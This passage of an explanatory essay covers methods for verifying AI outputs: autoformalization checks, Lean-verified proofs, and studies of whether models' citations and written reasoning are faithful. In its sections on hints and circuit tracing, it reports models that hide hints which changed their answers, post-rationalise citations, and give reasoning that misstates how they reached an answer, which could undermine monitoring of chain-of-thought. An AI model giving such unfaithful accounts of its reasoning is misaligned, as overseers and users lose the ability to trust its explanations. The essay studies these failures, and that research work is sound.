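There is also no formal standard for the task. Kekatos and colleagues sorted 121 works on formal methods in fact-checking by whether they formalise the claim, the reasoning, the checking system, the environment in which claims spread, or the legal obligations on those who run such systems. Methods for claims and reasoning are the most mature, but none of the works formally specifies how to turn a public statement into a checkable claim. Professional fact-checkers do this by hand, settling details such as the period,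 the population and the measure.

### Translating the formula back

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) describes a way to check a translation by reversing it. A model translates a rule into a formula, translates the formula back into English without seeing the rule, and then translates that English into a second formula. A solver checks whether one formula can be true while the other is false. If so, a model examines all four texts, decides which translation went wrong first, and redoes it. The system makes up to three such repairs.

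The researchers tried this on 150 rules from Texas traffic law and 77 from Texas wildlife law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Across both models and both sets of rules, the two formulas matched for 57 per cent of the rules at first and 83 per cent after repairs.

A match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the solver compares the two formulas only with each other. Suppose the model reverses the escort rule and then describes its formula accurately as "any escorted lorry over 12 tonnes may cross". Translating that sentence accurately gives the same reversed formula, so the check passes. Clark and Katz tested a similar check, using small models, on formulas they had deliberately made wrong. The check failed to reject 78 per cent of them in one collection and 84 per cent in another.

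Formulas that pass may still be more likely to be accurate, perhaps because a rule that is hard to translate in one direction is also hard to translate in the other. One of the researchers judged the accuracy of 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing which had passed. Thirteen of the 14 that had passed were accurate, compared with 8 of the 11 that had failed. The difference and the sample are both small, and most of the failures were false alarms.

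A small entailment classifier separately compares the original rule with the English back-translation. Among rules whose formulas matched, it labelled the two texts unrelated or contradictory about 15 per cent of the time, both before and after repairs. The repairs therefore do not seem to have produced agreement by distorting the rules' meaning, although the classifier is unreliable on legal text. Amrollahi and colleagues advise against using the formulas in safety-critical work unless an expert has reviewed them.

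### Running the formula on test cases

Sentences about computer programs allow a different check, because someone can run the program. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) presents Monty, a system that translates programmers' descriptions of what their code should do into logical formulas. According to one description, if an item is added to a list at a valid position, it will be found there afterwards. A list of three items has positions 0, 1 and 2, but a new item can also go at the end, in position 3. A formula that covers only positions 0 to 2 misses this case.

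Monty has a model write five candidate formulas. Monty then runs the program on many generated inputs and separates the candidates that always hold from those that sometimes fail. A failure doesn't prove that the translation is wrong, since the program may have a bug or the programmer may have described it incorrectly. So Monty keeps the best candidate from each group, which it chooses by having a model describe each formula in English and score how well its clauses match those of the original sentence. If two candidates remain, Monty finds a concrete case where they give different results and asks the programmer about it.

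For the escort rule, the question might be "A 40-tonne lorry has an escort but is not allowed to cross. Does this break the rule?" The answer is no under the correct formula and yes under the reversed one. A council official could identify the correct formula by answering the question, without being able to read either formula.

Liu and colleagues tested Monty on 541 tasks from 22 collections of Java code. On the main set of 416 tasks, 85 per cent of the first formulas from the open model GPT-oss were correct, compared with 93 per cent of the formulas Monty returned. With a smaller model, the share of correct formulas rose from 75 to 92 per cent. With GPT-5.5, on a subset of 96 tasks, it rose from 89 to 96 per cent.

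The results were much worse when the sentence was deliberately false or misleading. Of the formulas Monty returned for these sentences, only 61 per cent were correct with GPT-oss and 23 per cent with the smaller model. The researchers suggest that models tend to write formulas that look true of the code, which would be a problem in a tool for catching errors.

Monty still depends on a model to compare the two English descriptions and on a person to answer the final question. In the experiments, a program with the correct formula stood in for the person, so real programmers might answer less reliably. The escort rule has no program to run, so the only test cases would be questions to people about what it means.

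### Bracketing a sentence between two formulas

Some uses do not need an exact translation. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) distinguishes enforcing a rule from relying on it. A council that enforces a rule needs a formula at least as strict as the rule, so that it permits nothing the rule forbids. Someone who relies on other people obeying the rule needs a formula that assumes no more than the rule guarantees.

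Suppose the sign reads "Heavy lorries may cross only with an escort" and does not define "heavy". A model proposes four formulas. The first requires an escort for every lorry, and the others require one for lorries over 7.5, 12 and 20 tonnes respectively. The solver shows that each formula entails the next.

To find a formula for the council, the system starts with the strictest one and asks a model whether each successive relaxation is compatible with the sign. Raising the limit to 7.5 tonnes would let a 5-tonne lorry cross alone, and the model's answer is yes. Raising it to 12 tonnes would let a 10-tonne lorry cross alone, and the model's answer is uncertain, so the search stops and the council enforces the 7.5-tonne formula.

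For people relying on the sign, the search starts with the most lenient formula. In the model's output, the sign guarantees an escort for lorries over 20 tonnes and for a 15-tonne lorry, but not for a 10-tonne one. These people can therefore rely on the 12-tonne formula. Lorries between 7.5 and 12 tonnes remain uncertain, so someone should ask the council about them.

Acar and Goldweber prove that the chosen formulas are safe if the model never accepts a step it should reject, however poor the candidates are. Wrongly rejecting a step does less harm, because it only leaves the council with a stricter formula than necessary, or others with a weaker one. The researchers checked the proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify.

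They then tested the method on security rules for Amazon's cloud services. Experts judged its choices safe in all 20 cases. Choosing the most common formula was unsafe in 25 per cent of cases. Asking the same model one question about each whole formula was also unsafe in 25 per cent, and it rejected every candidate in another 30 per cent. Asking about small differences between formulas therefore seems to help, but 20 cases are few. A method that was unsafe one time in ten would still have about a 12 per cent chance of making safe choices in all of them.

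In a further 152 cases, a model flagged suspicious choices and the researchers inspected them, finding three that were unsafe. There may be others among the cases the model did not flag. The theorem assumes a model that never wrongly accepts a step. These failures show that this assumption does not always hold, but they do not refute the theorem.

### Deriving the possible readings by fixed rules

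Clark and Katz's system, FOL-Proof, makes the final check on a language model's translation with a grammar and a solver instead of the model. The large, hand-built grammar of English lists the possible analyses of a sentence, and fixed rules of compositional semantics turn them into formulas. "Every lorry crossed a bridge" gives two formulas, one for each order of the quantifiers. The solver checks whether the model's formula is equivalent to any of them. If it is, the system certifies the formula. It rejects the formula only if it has searched every reading it can handle and none matches. Otherwise it gives no verdict.

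The researchers tested the system on formulas with a single deliberate error, such as a reversed condition, a missing negation or a swapped quantifier. They also wrote a harder set of 2,000 long sentences, each paired with a formula, and half of the formulas were wrong. The other methods in the table used small open models and would probably do better with larger ones.

| Method, on the 2,000 long sentences | Correct formulas accepted | Wrong formulas rejected |
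|---|---|---|
| FOL-Proof | 100% | 100% |
| A language model as judge | 98.8% | 49.9% |
| Translating back and comparing formulas | 0.9% | 98.8% |
| Comparing clauses, as Monty does | 59.1% | 68.4% |

FOL-Proof also made no mistakes on more than 60,000 formulas for simpler sentences. But the sentences in these tests are far more regular than ordinary English. The system also often gives no verdict. When Clark and Katz required it to certify every premise and question, all the resulting answers were correct, but it answered only 26, 70 and 57 per cent of the questions in three collections. Its logic has no functions or equality, so it cannot check formulas such as weight(x) > 12 or limit = 12.

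This system relies on people's and models' interpretations of English at an earlier stage than the other systems do. Linguists wrote the grammar, and the researchers used a language model to help write settings for each collection, such as whether "cat" names an individual or a class. They tested those settings on examples from the same collections, so a new kind of text would need new settings and new tests.

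The grammar may also allow a reading that the writer didn't intend. When the system judged translations that models had produced, it certified some that rendered a sentence like "some lorry is not escorted" as "no lorry is escorted". The grammar allows this reading, but English speakers would hardly ever mean it, so someone still has to decide which reading the writer intended.

### Asking the model for truth values

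Another way to combine logic with a language model is to keep the reasoning in logic and ask the model only about basic facts. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system. When a proof depends on whether the Harlow bridge has a 12-tonne limit, software translates the formula into English and asks the model two separate questions.

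| Can the model verify the claim? | Can it refute the claim? | Value in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True |
| No | Yes | False |
| Yes | Yes | Both |
| No | No | Neither |

In ordinary logic, a contradiction entails every statement. If the model both verified and refuted the limit, the solver could prove that any lorry may cross. Allen and colleagues therefore use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction about one matter does not spread to others. The software also stores each answer so the model can't change it halfway through a proof.

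They prove that this arrangement preserves soundness, meaning that whenever the rules derive a conclusion from some premises, the conclusion is true under any set of answers that makes the premises true. The proof is short because a model's answers are just one way of assigning truth values to the basic claims, and logicians had already shown that the rules work for every such assignment. These include the assignment in which the model is wrong about every basic claim, so the theorem rules out errors in the derivation but doesn't establish whether the limit is 12 tonnes.

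The researchers tested only the question-answering part, because they had not yet built the full reasoner. They used 400 pairs of a question and a proposed answer from each of two collections. The larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave a clear "true" or "false" for just under 60 per cent of the pairs. On those, they scored 0.70 and 0.74 on a measure where 1 is perfect. When asked a single question about every pair, they scored 0.63 and 0.66. For about 30 per cent of the pairs, the models both verified and refuted the answer. Newer models may do better, but the theorem does not depend on how well they do.

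### Financial claims

Translation is easier when somebody has already fixed what the terms refer to. American companies file accounts in a format called XBRL, which labels each figure with what it measures, its period and its unit. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) uses these labels to check a language model's answers to numerical questions.

For example, suppose the question is what Apple's total operating expenses were in 2025. Apple's filing for that year gives $34,550 million for research and development and $27,601 million for selling and administration. VeriFin finds the two figures by their labels, takes the rule for adding them from the filing's own list of calculations, and gets $62,151 million. A solver accepts an answer only if it is within half a million dollars of this total, to allow for rounding. If VeriFin can't find a figure, or a documented formula for combining the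 figures, it gives no verdict.

A language model still interprets the question and proposes the relevant figures. But the values come from the filing and the formula from a documented source, so the answer being checked can't influence either.

In one test with 600 questions, VeriFin accepted none of the 92 wrong answers. It gave no verdict on 1.2 per cent of the answers, and 92.2 per cent of its verdicts were correct. Its mistakes were all rejections of correct answers.

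*FinVerify* (2026), a later project that reuses some of VeriFin's test answers, warns against treating an accepted claim as an audit opinion. The solver shows that an answer agrees with the filing, but the filing, like the bridge's inspection report, could be wrong.

### Why mathematics suits this method

The most striking successes are in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture in every dimension. It passed verification in Lean, as the Chinese outlet 观点新媒体 reported in *OpenAI宣布三项科学新成果 数学与计算机成果通过Lean验证* (2026).

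On 2 December Anthropic published a five-page proof by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns operators, rules that move the points of an infinite-dimensional space in a regular way. It asks whether every such operator on a Hilbert space, a space with well-behaved lengths and angles, keeps some smaller part of the space within itself. Claude constructed an operator that does not. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes how the site rebuilt the Lean version of the proof and ran it through three independent proof checkers, and all three accepted it.

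Mathematical terms have exact definitions, which avoids much of the difficulty with the escort rule. Lean's shared library already defines a Hilbert space, for example, so a model doesn't have to choose a meaning as it would for "heavy". The premises of the bridge proof also include the contents of a report and the weights of lorries, any of which might be wrong, while Claude's proof rests on definitions and three standard axioms, which no measurement could refute.

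A person also has less to read. A proof may run to thousands of lines, but once Lean has accepted it, a mathematician only needs to check the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses. Amrollahi and colleagues similarly say that an author can read one formal theorem and compare it with the original, whereas their own legal rules drew on nearly 200 predicates, too many to check by hand on a large scale.

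Someone has to check that the Lean statement matches the original conjecture. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, which covers ten results OpenAI released earlier, points out that Lean guarantees only the statement written in Lean, and that a mistake in translating the conjecture gives a true theorem about something else, with no error message. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model that found the arguments also wrote the Lean versions, so a misunderstanding of the problem could have affected both.

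For the invariant subspace problem, mathematicians already had counterexamples in Banach spaces, a broader class that includes Hilbert spaces. If the Lean statement had required only a Banach space, even a correct proof would have added nothing new. Go Check Yourself therefore traced every term in the statement back to its definition and confirmed that the theorem is about Hilbert spaces.

Such checks can lag behind the proofs. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released work on 372 open problems, and 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer reported in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

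A formal theorem can also cover less than the paper it accompanies. In December OpenAI released six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which holds that any space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere is also equivalent to it under smooth changes. Lean accepted a counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture. But as GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains, the papers also argue that infinitely many such spaces exist, and a proof of one counterexample does not establish that.

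## Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

Lean accepts a valid proof however someone found it, but a reader of an ordinary answer may also care how the model reached it. The haulage firm can ask whether the inspection report supports the claim that no loaded lorry can safely cross the Harlow bridge, and also whether the model got the claim from the report. A model might produce the claim from patterns in its training text and then attach a report that happens to agree. Provers, classifiers and human judges test only whether the report supports the claim, so they can't show whether the stated reasons are faithful, which depends on how the model reached its answer.

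### Having a reason and believing because of it

Philosophers draw the same distinction for people. Suppose a dispatcher has read the inspection report but believes the bridge is unsafe only because of a dream. The dispatcher has a good reason for the belief, the report, so the belief has what philosophers call propositional justification. But it lacks doxastic justification, because the dispatcher doesn't hold it for that reason.

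On a common view, a belief rests on a reason only if the reason causes or sustains it. In 1971 the philosopher Keith Lehrer challenged this with a story about a lawyer whose client is accused of eight murders. Tarot cards convince the lawyer that the client did not commit the eighth. The lawyer then finds a complicated but sound argument for the same conclusion. The crimes are so horrifying that the lawyer would never have accepted the argument without faith in the cards.

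Lehrer concluded that the lawyer knows the client is innocent of the eighth murder, even though the argument did not produce the lawyer's belief. Supporters of the causal view deny that the lawyer knows this, because the lawyer would have trusted the cards just as firmly if they had been wrong. Both sides can agree that the argument is sound, so a judge who checks it can rely on it regardless of what convinced the lawyer.

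### How people explain their own choices

People often give reasons that did not produce their choices. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence of this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, shoppers chose which of four identical pairs of stockings, laid out in a row, was the best. About 40 per cent chose the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and almost all denied that it could have mattered.

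In another study, people who had memorised the word pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a brand of detergent. They said they chose it because it was the best-known brand, or because their mother used it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in such cases infer a plausible cause for their choice, as an outsider would, rather than observing the actual cause. In several experiments, people who had only heard the situation described gave much the same explanations as those who had been in it.

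In *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014), Ben Newell and David Shanks questioned the stocking study. Shoppers may have examined the pairs from left to right and switched to each new pair unless it seemed worse. Their judgements of quality would then have produced the choice, and position would have affected only the order of comparison.

In an experiment that Petter Johansson and colleagues published in 2005, 120 people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. In some trials, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed participants the face they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, some participants praised features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings, which cannot have produced the choice.

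These studies concern people, and a language model may work quite differently. But they show that even a sincere, fluent explanation can be a confabulation, so how a model words its explanation is poor evidence that the explanation is faithful.

### Citations the model may not have needed

Many chatbots search for documents, add them to the model's input and have the model cite them by number. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, call such a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

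- The document is one of those the system retrieved.
- The document supports the claim.
- The document had a causal effect on the claim.

A citation can meet the first two conditions and fail the third. A model asked for the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" because of its training and then cite a retrieved document that agrees. This is a post-rationalised citation, because the model would have made the claim without the document, and readers cannot detect it from the answer alone.

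Wallat and colleagues therefore looked for an effect that faithful citations should not show. If someone adds irrelevant text to the input and the answer stays the same, the citations should stay the same too. They tested this on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer with citations. The questions were 1,444 real ones from a collection called Natural Questions. For each, a search system supplied five short passages from Wikipedia. The test then went as follows:

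1. The model answers the question and cites passages for particular phrases. For example, it names Carl Weathers as the actor who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*.
2. The researchers add the phrase "Carl Weathers" to the end of another passage.
3. The model answers again, with the altered passage in its input.
4. If the phrase appears in the new answer, the researchers check whether the model now cites the altered passage for it.

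In this example, the altered passage described Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model cited it for the actor's name, alongside the two passages it had cited before.

| Passage that received the phrase | Tests | Phrase appeared again | Model cited the altered passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random passage from another question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| A passage the model had marked as relevant but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
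| A passage the model had cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The paper's abstract states that "up to 57%" of citations lack faithfulness. That figure (273 of 476) measures how often planting a phrase in a passage led the model to cite that passage under the most favourable conditions, not how many of its ordinary citations are post-rationalised. The model could have learned the actor's name from a passage about *Rocky* and also cited the Nixon passage because it contained the same words. Command R+ also cited freely, averaging three of the five passages for each phrase.

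The researchers checked whether the altered passages contained the answer. The model reproduced the phrase in 14 to 21 per cent of cases when given only the altered passage, and in roughly 30 to 40 per cent when given passages it had originally cited. Most altered passages therefore probably did not contain enough to answer the question. The rate for the original passages was surprisingly low, which suggests that the model's answers changed easily whenever its input did.

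### Repeating the test with a control

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so a passage with a planted phrase could gain a citation only if another passage lost it. When asked who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. The researchers then added four words from this answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the article was still in its input.

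The researchers also added a control, which measures how often the model would have cited the passage without the planted words. This matters most for passages the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer. Without planting, the model cited such a passage every time, because the researchers had chosen passages that it cited. After planting, it cited the passage somewhere in its answer in 79 to 90 per cent of cases, so this high rate does not show that the planted words caused the citations.

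The control rate was zero for passages the model had not cited. Planted words drew the citation away in 14 per cent of cases on Natural Questions, and in 9 and 15 per cent on two other collections that use Wikipedia. The rate was 3 per cent on a collection of web pages. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven on Wikipedia questions is unfaithful, but their rate has the same limitation as the 57 per cent. It measures how often copied words can move a citation, which doesn't establish how often the model post-rationalises a citation when nobody has planted anything.

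They also acknowledge that the model may instead have cited the cartoon summary because it followed instructions too literally. The prompt told it to answer only from the passages, and after planting, the summary did contain the words of the answer. They have not checked by hand how often this explanation fits.

Three other models were copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that their developers had trained to search for information by rewarding correct answers. Two of them moved their citations about as often as the original model, and the third did so slightly more often on the web pages. The experiment would probably have detected an improvement of seven percentage points or more. It is unsurprising that none appeared, because the reward didn't depend on which passage a model cited.

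### Support and origin can call for different citations

Citations that a model writes as part of its answer may reflect what produced the answer, but citations that software adds to a finished answer can't have produced it. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared the two approaches on four collections of questions and claims, mostly using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On FEVER, a fact-checking collection, the best method that cited while writing scored 94 per cent for correctness but included only 27 per cent of the reference citations. Adding citations afterwards scored 75 per cent for correctness and included 74 per cent of the reference citations.

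Two librarians also judged samples from every collection. They found proper support for every claim in 78 per cent of the answers with citations added afterwards, and in 69 per cent of the others. Saxena and colleagues therefore recommend adding citations afterwards for most high-stakes work. This is reasonable advice for readers who will check the claims against the sources, but citations added afterwards don't show where the claims came from.

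*Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) studies cases where a model answers correctly but cites incomplete evidence. Suppose the haulage firm asks for the weight limit on the county's oldest bridge. One document states that the Harlow bridge is the oldest, and another gives its limit. If the model cites only the second document, the firm can't confirm that the limit is for the right bridge.

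Eighteen models answered questions with known evidence, and only correct answers were counted. When one document was enough, all but the smallest models cited it almost every time. When a question needed two to four documents, GPT-5.2 cited 87 per cent of the necessary documents, and Llama-3.1-8B only 54 per cent. Models most reliably cited the document that contained the final answer, and often left out those needed for earlier steps.

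When a model already has the answer from training, Buchmann and Gurevych want it to cite a supporting document anyway, so that the reader can check the claim. Wallat and colleagues want it instead to omit the citation or name its own memory as the source. A system could satisfy both by labelling some documents "supports this claim" and others "used to write this claim", but it would need a way to tell which documents it had used.

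Reasons that a model writes to fit an answer can also be poor reasons. In *Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, researchers gave models questions with their correct answers and asked why the answers were correct. The explanations often failed to match the reference reasoning, even for questions the models could answer unaided. Many left out key facts or used faulty reasoning. Supplying the evidence helped considerably on one of the two collections of questions, but less on the other. An explanation that doesn't match the reference can still be good, since there may be more than one good argument for an answer. The failures still matter because developers often use explanations like these to train other models.

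### Altering a premise

A more direct test is to change a cited premise and see whether the answer changes. Someone could replace "12 tonnes" with "40 tonnes" in the model's copy of the inspection report. If the model still cites the report for a limit of 12 tonnes, the report did not produce that figure. If the model answers 40 tonnes, the report can affect its answer.

Neither outcome proves whether the report influenced the original answer. A model that learned the 12-tonne limit in training might follow the report only when the two conflict. The report would then have made no difference to the original answer, although the altered answer suggests that it did. Conversely, if the training and the report are each enough to produce the answer, removing one changes nothing, even if both contributed. Wallat and colleagues left this kind of test for later work because they thought interpreting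 it would require a better understanding of what happens inside the model.

Changing a model's written reasoning can test whether its answer depends on that reasoning. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut short the reasoning of Claude models, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises their finding that the reasoning's effect on the answer varied widely from task to task. A model can therefore rely on its stated reasons in one task and barely use them in another.

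### Planting a hint

Researchers can also add a known influence to the prompt and check whether the model's stated reasons mention it. Suppose a researcher gives a model a multiple-choice question about the weight limit on the Harlow bridge, and the model answers 12 tonnes. The researcher asks again with the added line "An engineer at the council thinks it is 20 tonnes". If the model switches to 20 tonnes, the hint probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning would mention the engineer.

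In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models test questions with six kinds of hint. Some hints suggested an answer openly, while others hid it in places such as the code for marking the test. When a hint changed a model's answer, its stated reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

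Young tested the same kinds of hint on 12 open models with 498 questions. The models acknowledged the hints at rates ranging from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the models' written reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers, so someone who reads only the answers would miss most of them.

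Anthropic wrote in its reports on newer Claude models that the test no longer worked because the models had largely stopped following hints. The forum post *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* disputes this. Its author, working with an automated research system at Redwood Research, tested 30 models, including recent versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. All still followed hints, though newer Claude models did so less than older ones. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely acknowledged them.

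Every model acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, typically by 34 percentage points. Some of this gap arose because models did not always use the correct hints, and so had nothing to acknowledge. The researcher gave correct hints only on questions that the model had first got wrong, but a model sometimes solves such a question by itself on a second attempt. Removing questions that a model could sometimes solve alone reduced the typical gap to 19 points.

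These rates also depend on how the reasoning is judged. Claude 3 Opus found far fewer acknowledgements than Claude Opus 4.8 in the same texts from DeepSeek-R1, and nobody has established which was right. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For many of the newest models, outsiders can read only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave out an acknowledgement or add one.

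Even a perfect judge would detect only the influence that the researcher planted. A model that acknowledges every hint about the bridge could still be repeating a figure from its training without any sign of this in its reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) describes a way to find such influences without planting anything. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered "yes" to a question comparing the release dates of two films, and "yes" again when the question was reversed. The two answers can't both be right, and the paper suggests that the model may have tended to say "yes" and then produced reasons to fit. But this method can't detect hidden influences that produce consistent answers.

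Newer models also solve more problems without any visible reasoning, which leaves less for any of these tests to examine.

### Tracing the computation

Researchers can try to trace the computation inside the model that produced an answer, instead of inferring it from inputs and outputs. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a second, more interpretable system to imitate parts of the model, then used it to map which internal features influenced which others.

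For example, the model correctly completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The map showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". To test the map, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". So the model used Texas as an intermediate step, although the map also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

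The same method can expose unfaithful reasoning. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, the education company DeepLearning.AI's summary of the research, describes what happened when the model was asked to check a suggested answer to a difficult calculation. Its written reasoning appeared to confirm the answer, which was wrong, but the map showed that the model had worked backwards from it. Without a suggested answer, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, but the map indicated that it had guessed.

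van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, traced how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comes to add a citation. They gave it questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" with either a relevant document or an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's tendency to start a citation. Much depended on whether the document and the question named the same thing, in this case Uganda. The part of the computation that represented the answer itself, "Kampala", was not among the most decisive.

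The citation may therefore come from a process partly separate from the one that produces the answer. Van Dort and Heuss restored over 90 per cent of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers, by slightly strengthening the components they had identified. This supports their account, but the model was small and the documents were single sentences. They also traced what led to the citation, which does not establish whether the answer "Kampala" came from the document or from training.

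Lindsey and colleagues' tracing gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations captured a small part of what the model did. Their published cases are successes, so they show that a model can produce unfaithful reasons but not how often it does. Outsiders can't trace most commercial models because they have no access to the models' internal values.

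### When it matters how an answer arose

The haulage firm can rely on the conclusion of the bridge argument if it has checked all four premises and the proof is valid, even if the model guessed the answer first and wrote the proof afterwards. Further information can't make a valid proof invalid; it can only cast doubt on a premise, for example by revealing a typing error in the report.

Most evidence is different, because further evidence can change how likely a claim is. Suppose the firm wants to know whether builders have strengthened the Harlow bridge since the inspection, and starts with even odds. Of ten independent sources, five favour the claim, each doubling the odds that it is true, and five oppose it, each halving the odds.

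| Sources the firm sees | Calculation | Odds that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 1 × 2⁵ × (½)⁵ | 1 to 1 |
| Only the five in favour | 1 × 2⁵ | 32 to 1 |
| Only the five against | 1 × (½)⁵ | 1 to 32 |

If the model cites only the five favourable sources, even odds look like 32 to 1, or a probability of 97 per cent. Every citation could be genuine, accurate and relevant, so checking them one by one would not reveal the omission.

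How the model found its sources therefore affects how strongly they support the claim. If it had settled on "yes" and searched only for support, it would have presented five favourable sources whether the claim was true or false, so a firm that knew this should stay at even odds. The same error can occur even when the stated reasons did produce the answer. If the search engine had returned only the favourable sources, they might have led the model to its answer, but odds of 32 to 1 would still be wrong. The firm needs a record of everything the search found, including what the model left out.

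Faithfulness also matters for predicting and correcting a model's answers. If the weight limit came from the inspection report, the model will probably give the right limit for other bridges with reliable reports, and correcting an error in the report should correct the answer. Neither follows if the model settled on the limit first and cited the report afterwards. Some safety researchers hope to detect dangerous behaviour by monitoring models' written reasoning, which could fail if the reasoning omits what drove the behaviour. Young notes Bowen Baker and colleagues' argument that monitoring can still be useful, because reasoning that does not fully match the computation may contain warning signs.

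### How citations affect readers' trust

Readers seldom have the information to tell whether a citation is post-rationalised, but citations can still affect how much they trust an answer. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, recruited 303 people online and let each ask ChatGPT ten questions. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations to web pages relevant to the answer, and others saw random pages from earlier participants' questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

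| Citations shown | Average trust |
|---|---|
| None | 7.73 |
| One | 8.10 |
| Five | 8.17 |

The difference between one citation and five was not statistically significant. After the researchers adjusted for age, education and other factors, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citations. Random citations raised it by about 0.13 points, which was 0.27 less than relevant ones. The paper's abstract reports that even random citations increased trust, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

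The researchers counted a citation as checked if a participant moved the mouse over its number, which showed its web address. Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, and gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. Checking may have reduced their trust, or people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check. People who checked a random citation did not rate the chatbot's later answers lower.

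ChatGPT wrote each answer first, and the software then searched the web for pages that matched it, so even the relevant citations played no part in producing the answers. The citations increased trust even though they were all post-rationalised.

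## What agreement among statements can show

Someone who distrusts a citation can look for other sources that agree with it. If the inspection report, the council's website and a drivers' forum all give 12 tonnes as the limit on the Harlow bridge, most people will feel surer of the figure than if they had seen only one of them. But each source only adds another statement, and a reader can ask why anyone should believe that statement too.

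### Three ways a chain of reasons can go

If a person keeps asking for reasons, the chain of reasons stops somewhere, returns to a claim it has already used, or never ends. In *Fading Foundations*, Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017) trace this observation to Agrippa, a Greek sceptic who probably lived in the first century AD. Agrippa's school thought all three outcomes equally bad and recommended suspending judgement. Philosophers who reject that advice have to defend one of the three.

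Foundationalists hold that a chain of reasons may stop at a belief whose support does not come from another belief. Descartes wanted such beliefs to be beyond doubt, but few beliefs are, and those few support very little. Modern foundationalists do not require certainty. An engineer who sees a gauge needle pointing at 12 has some reason to believe it points there, even though she could be mistaken and has no other claim to support her belief.

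The main objection is that stopping there seems arbitrary. If nothing makes this belief a better place to stop than any other, she could have stopped anywhere. If something does, such as the reliability of eyesight in good light, that is a further claim that needs its own reason. Some foundationalists reply that her eyesight only has to be reliable, whether or not she can show that it is. That may be enough to justify the engineer's belief, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know whether to trust her.

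Coherentists think beliefs can support one another without forming a linear chain. In 1985 Laurence BonJour argued that justification belongs primarily to a whole system of beliefs, and that a single belief is justified by fitting into that system. Erik Olsson's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, illustrates this fit with an example. Suppose John was at the scene of a robbery, owns the type of gun the robber used, and deposited a large sum in his bank account the next day. None of these claims follows from the other two, but any two make the third more likely. BonJour counted such connections in a system's favour and unexplained anomalies against it.

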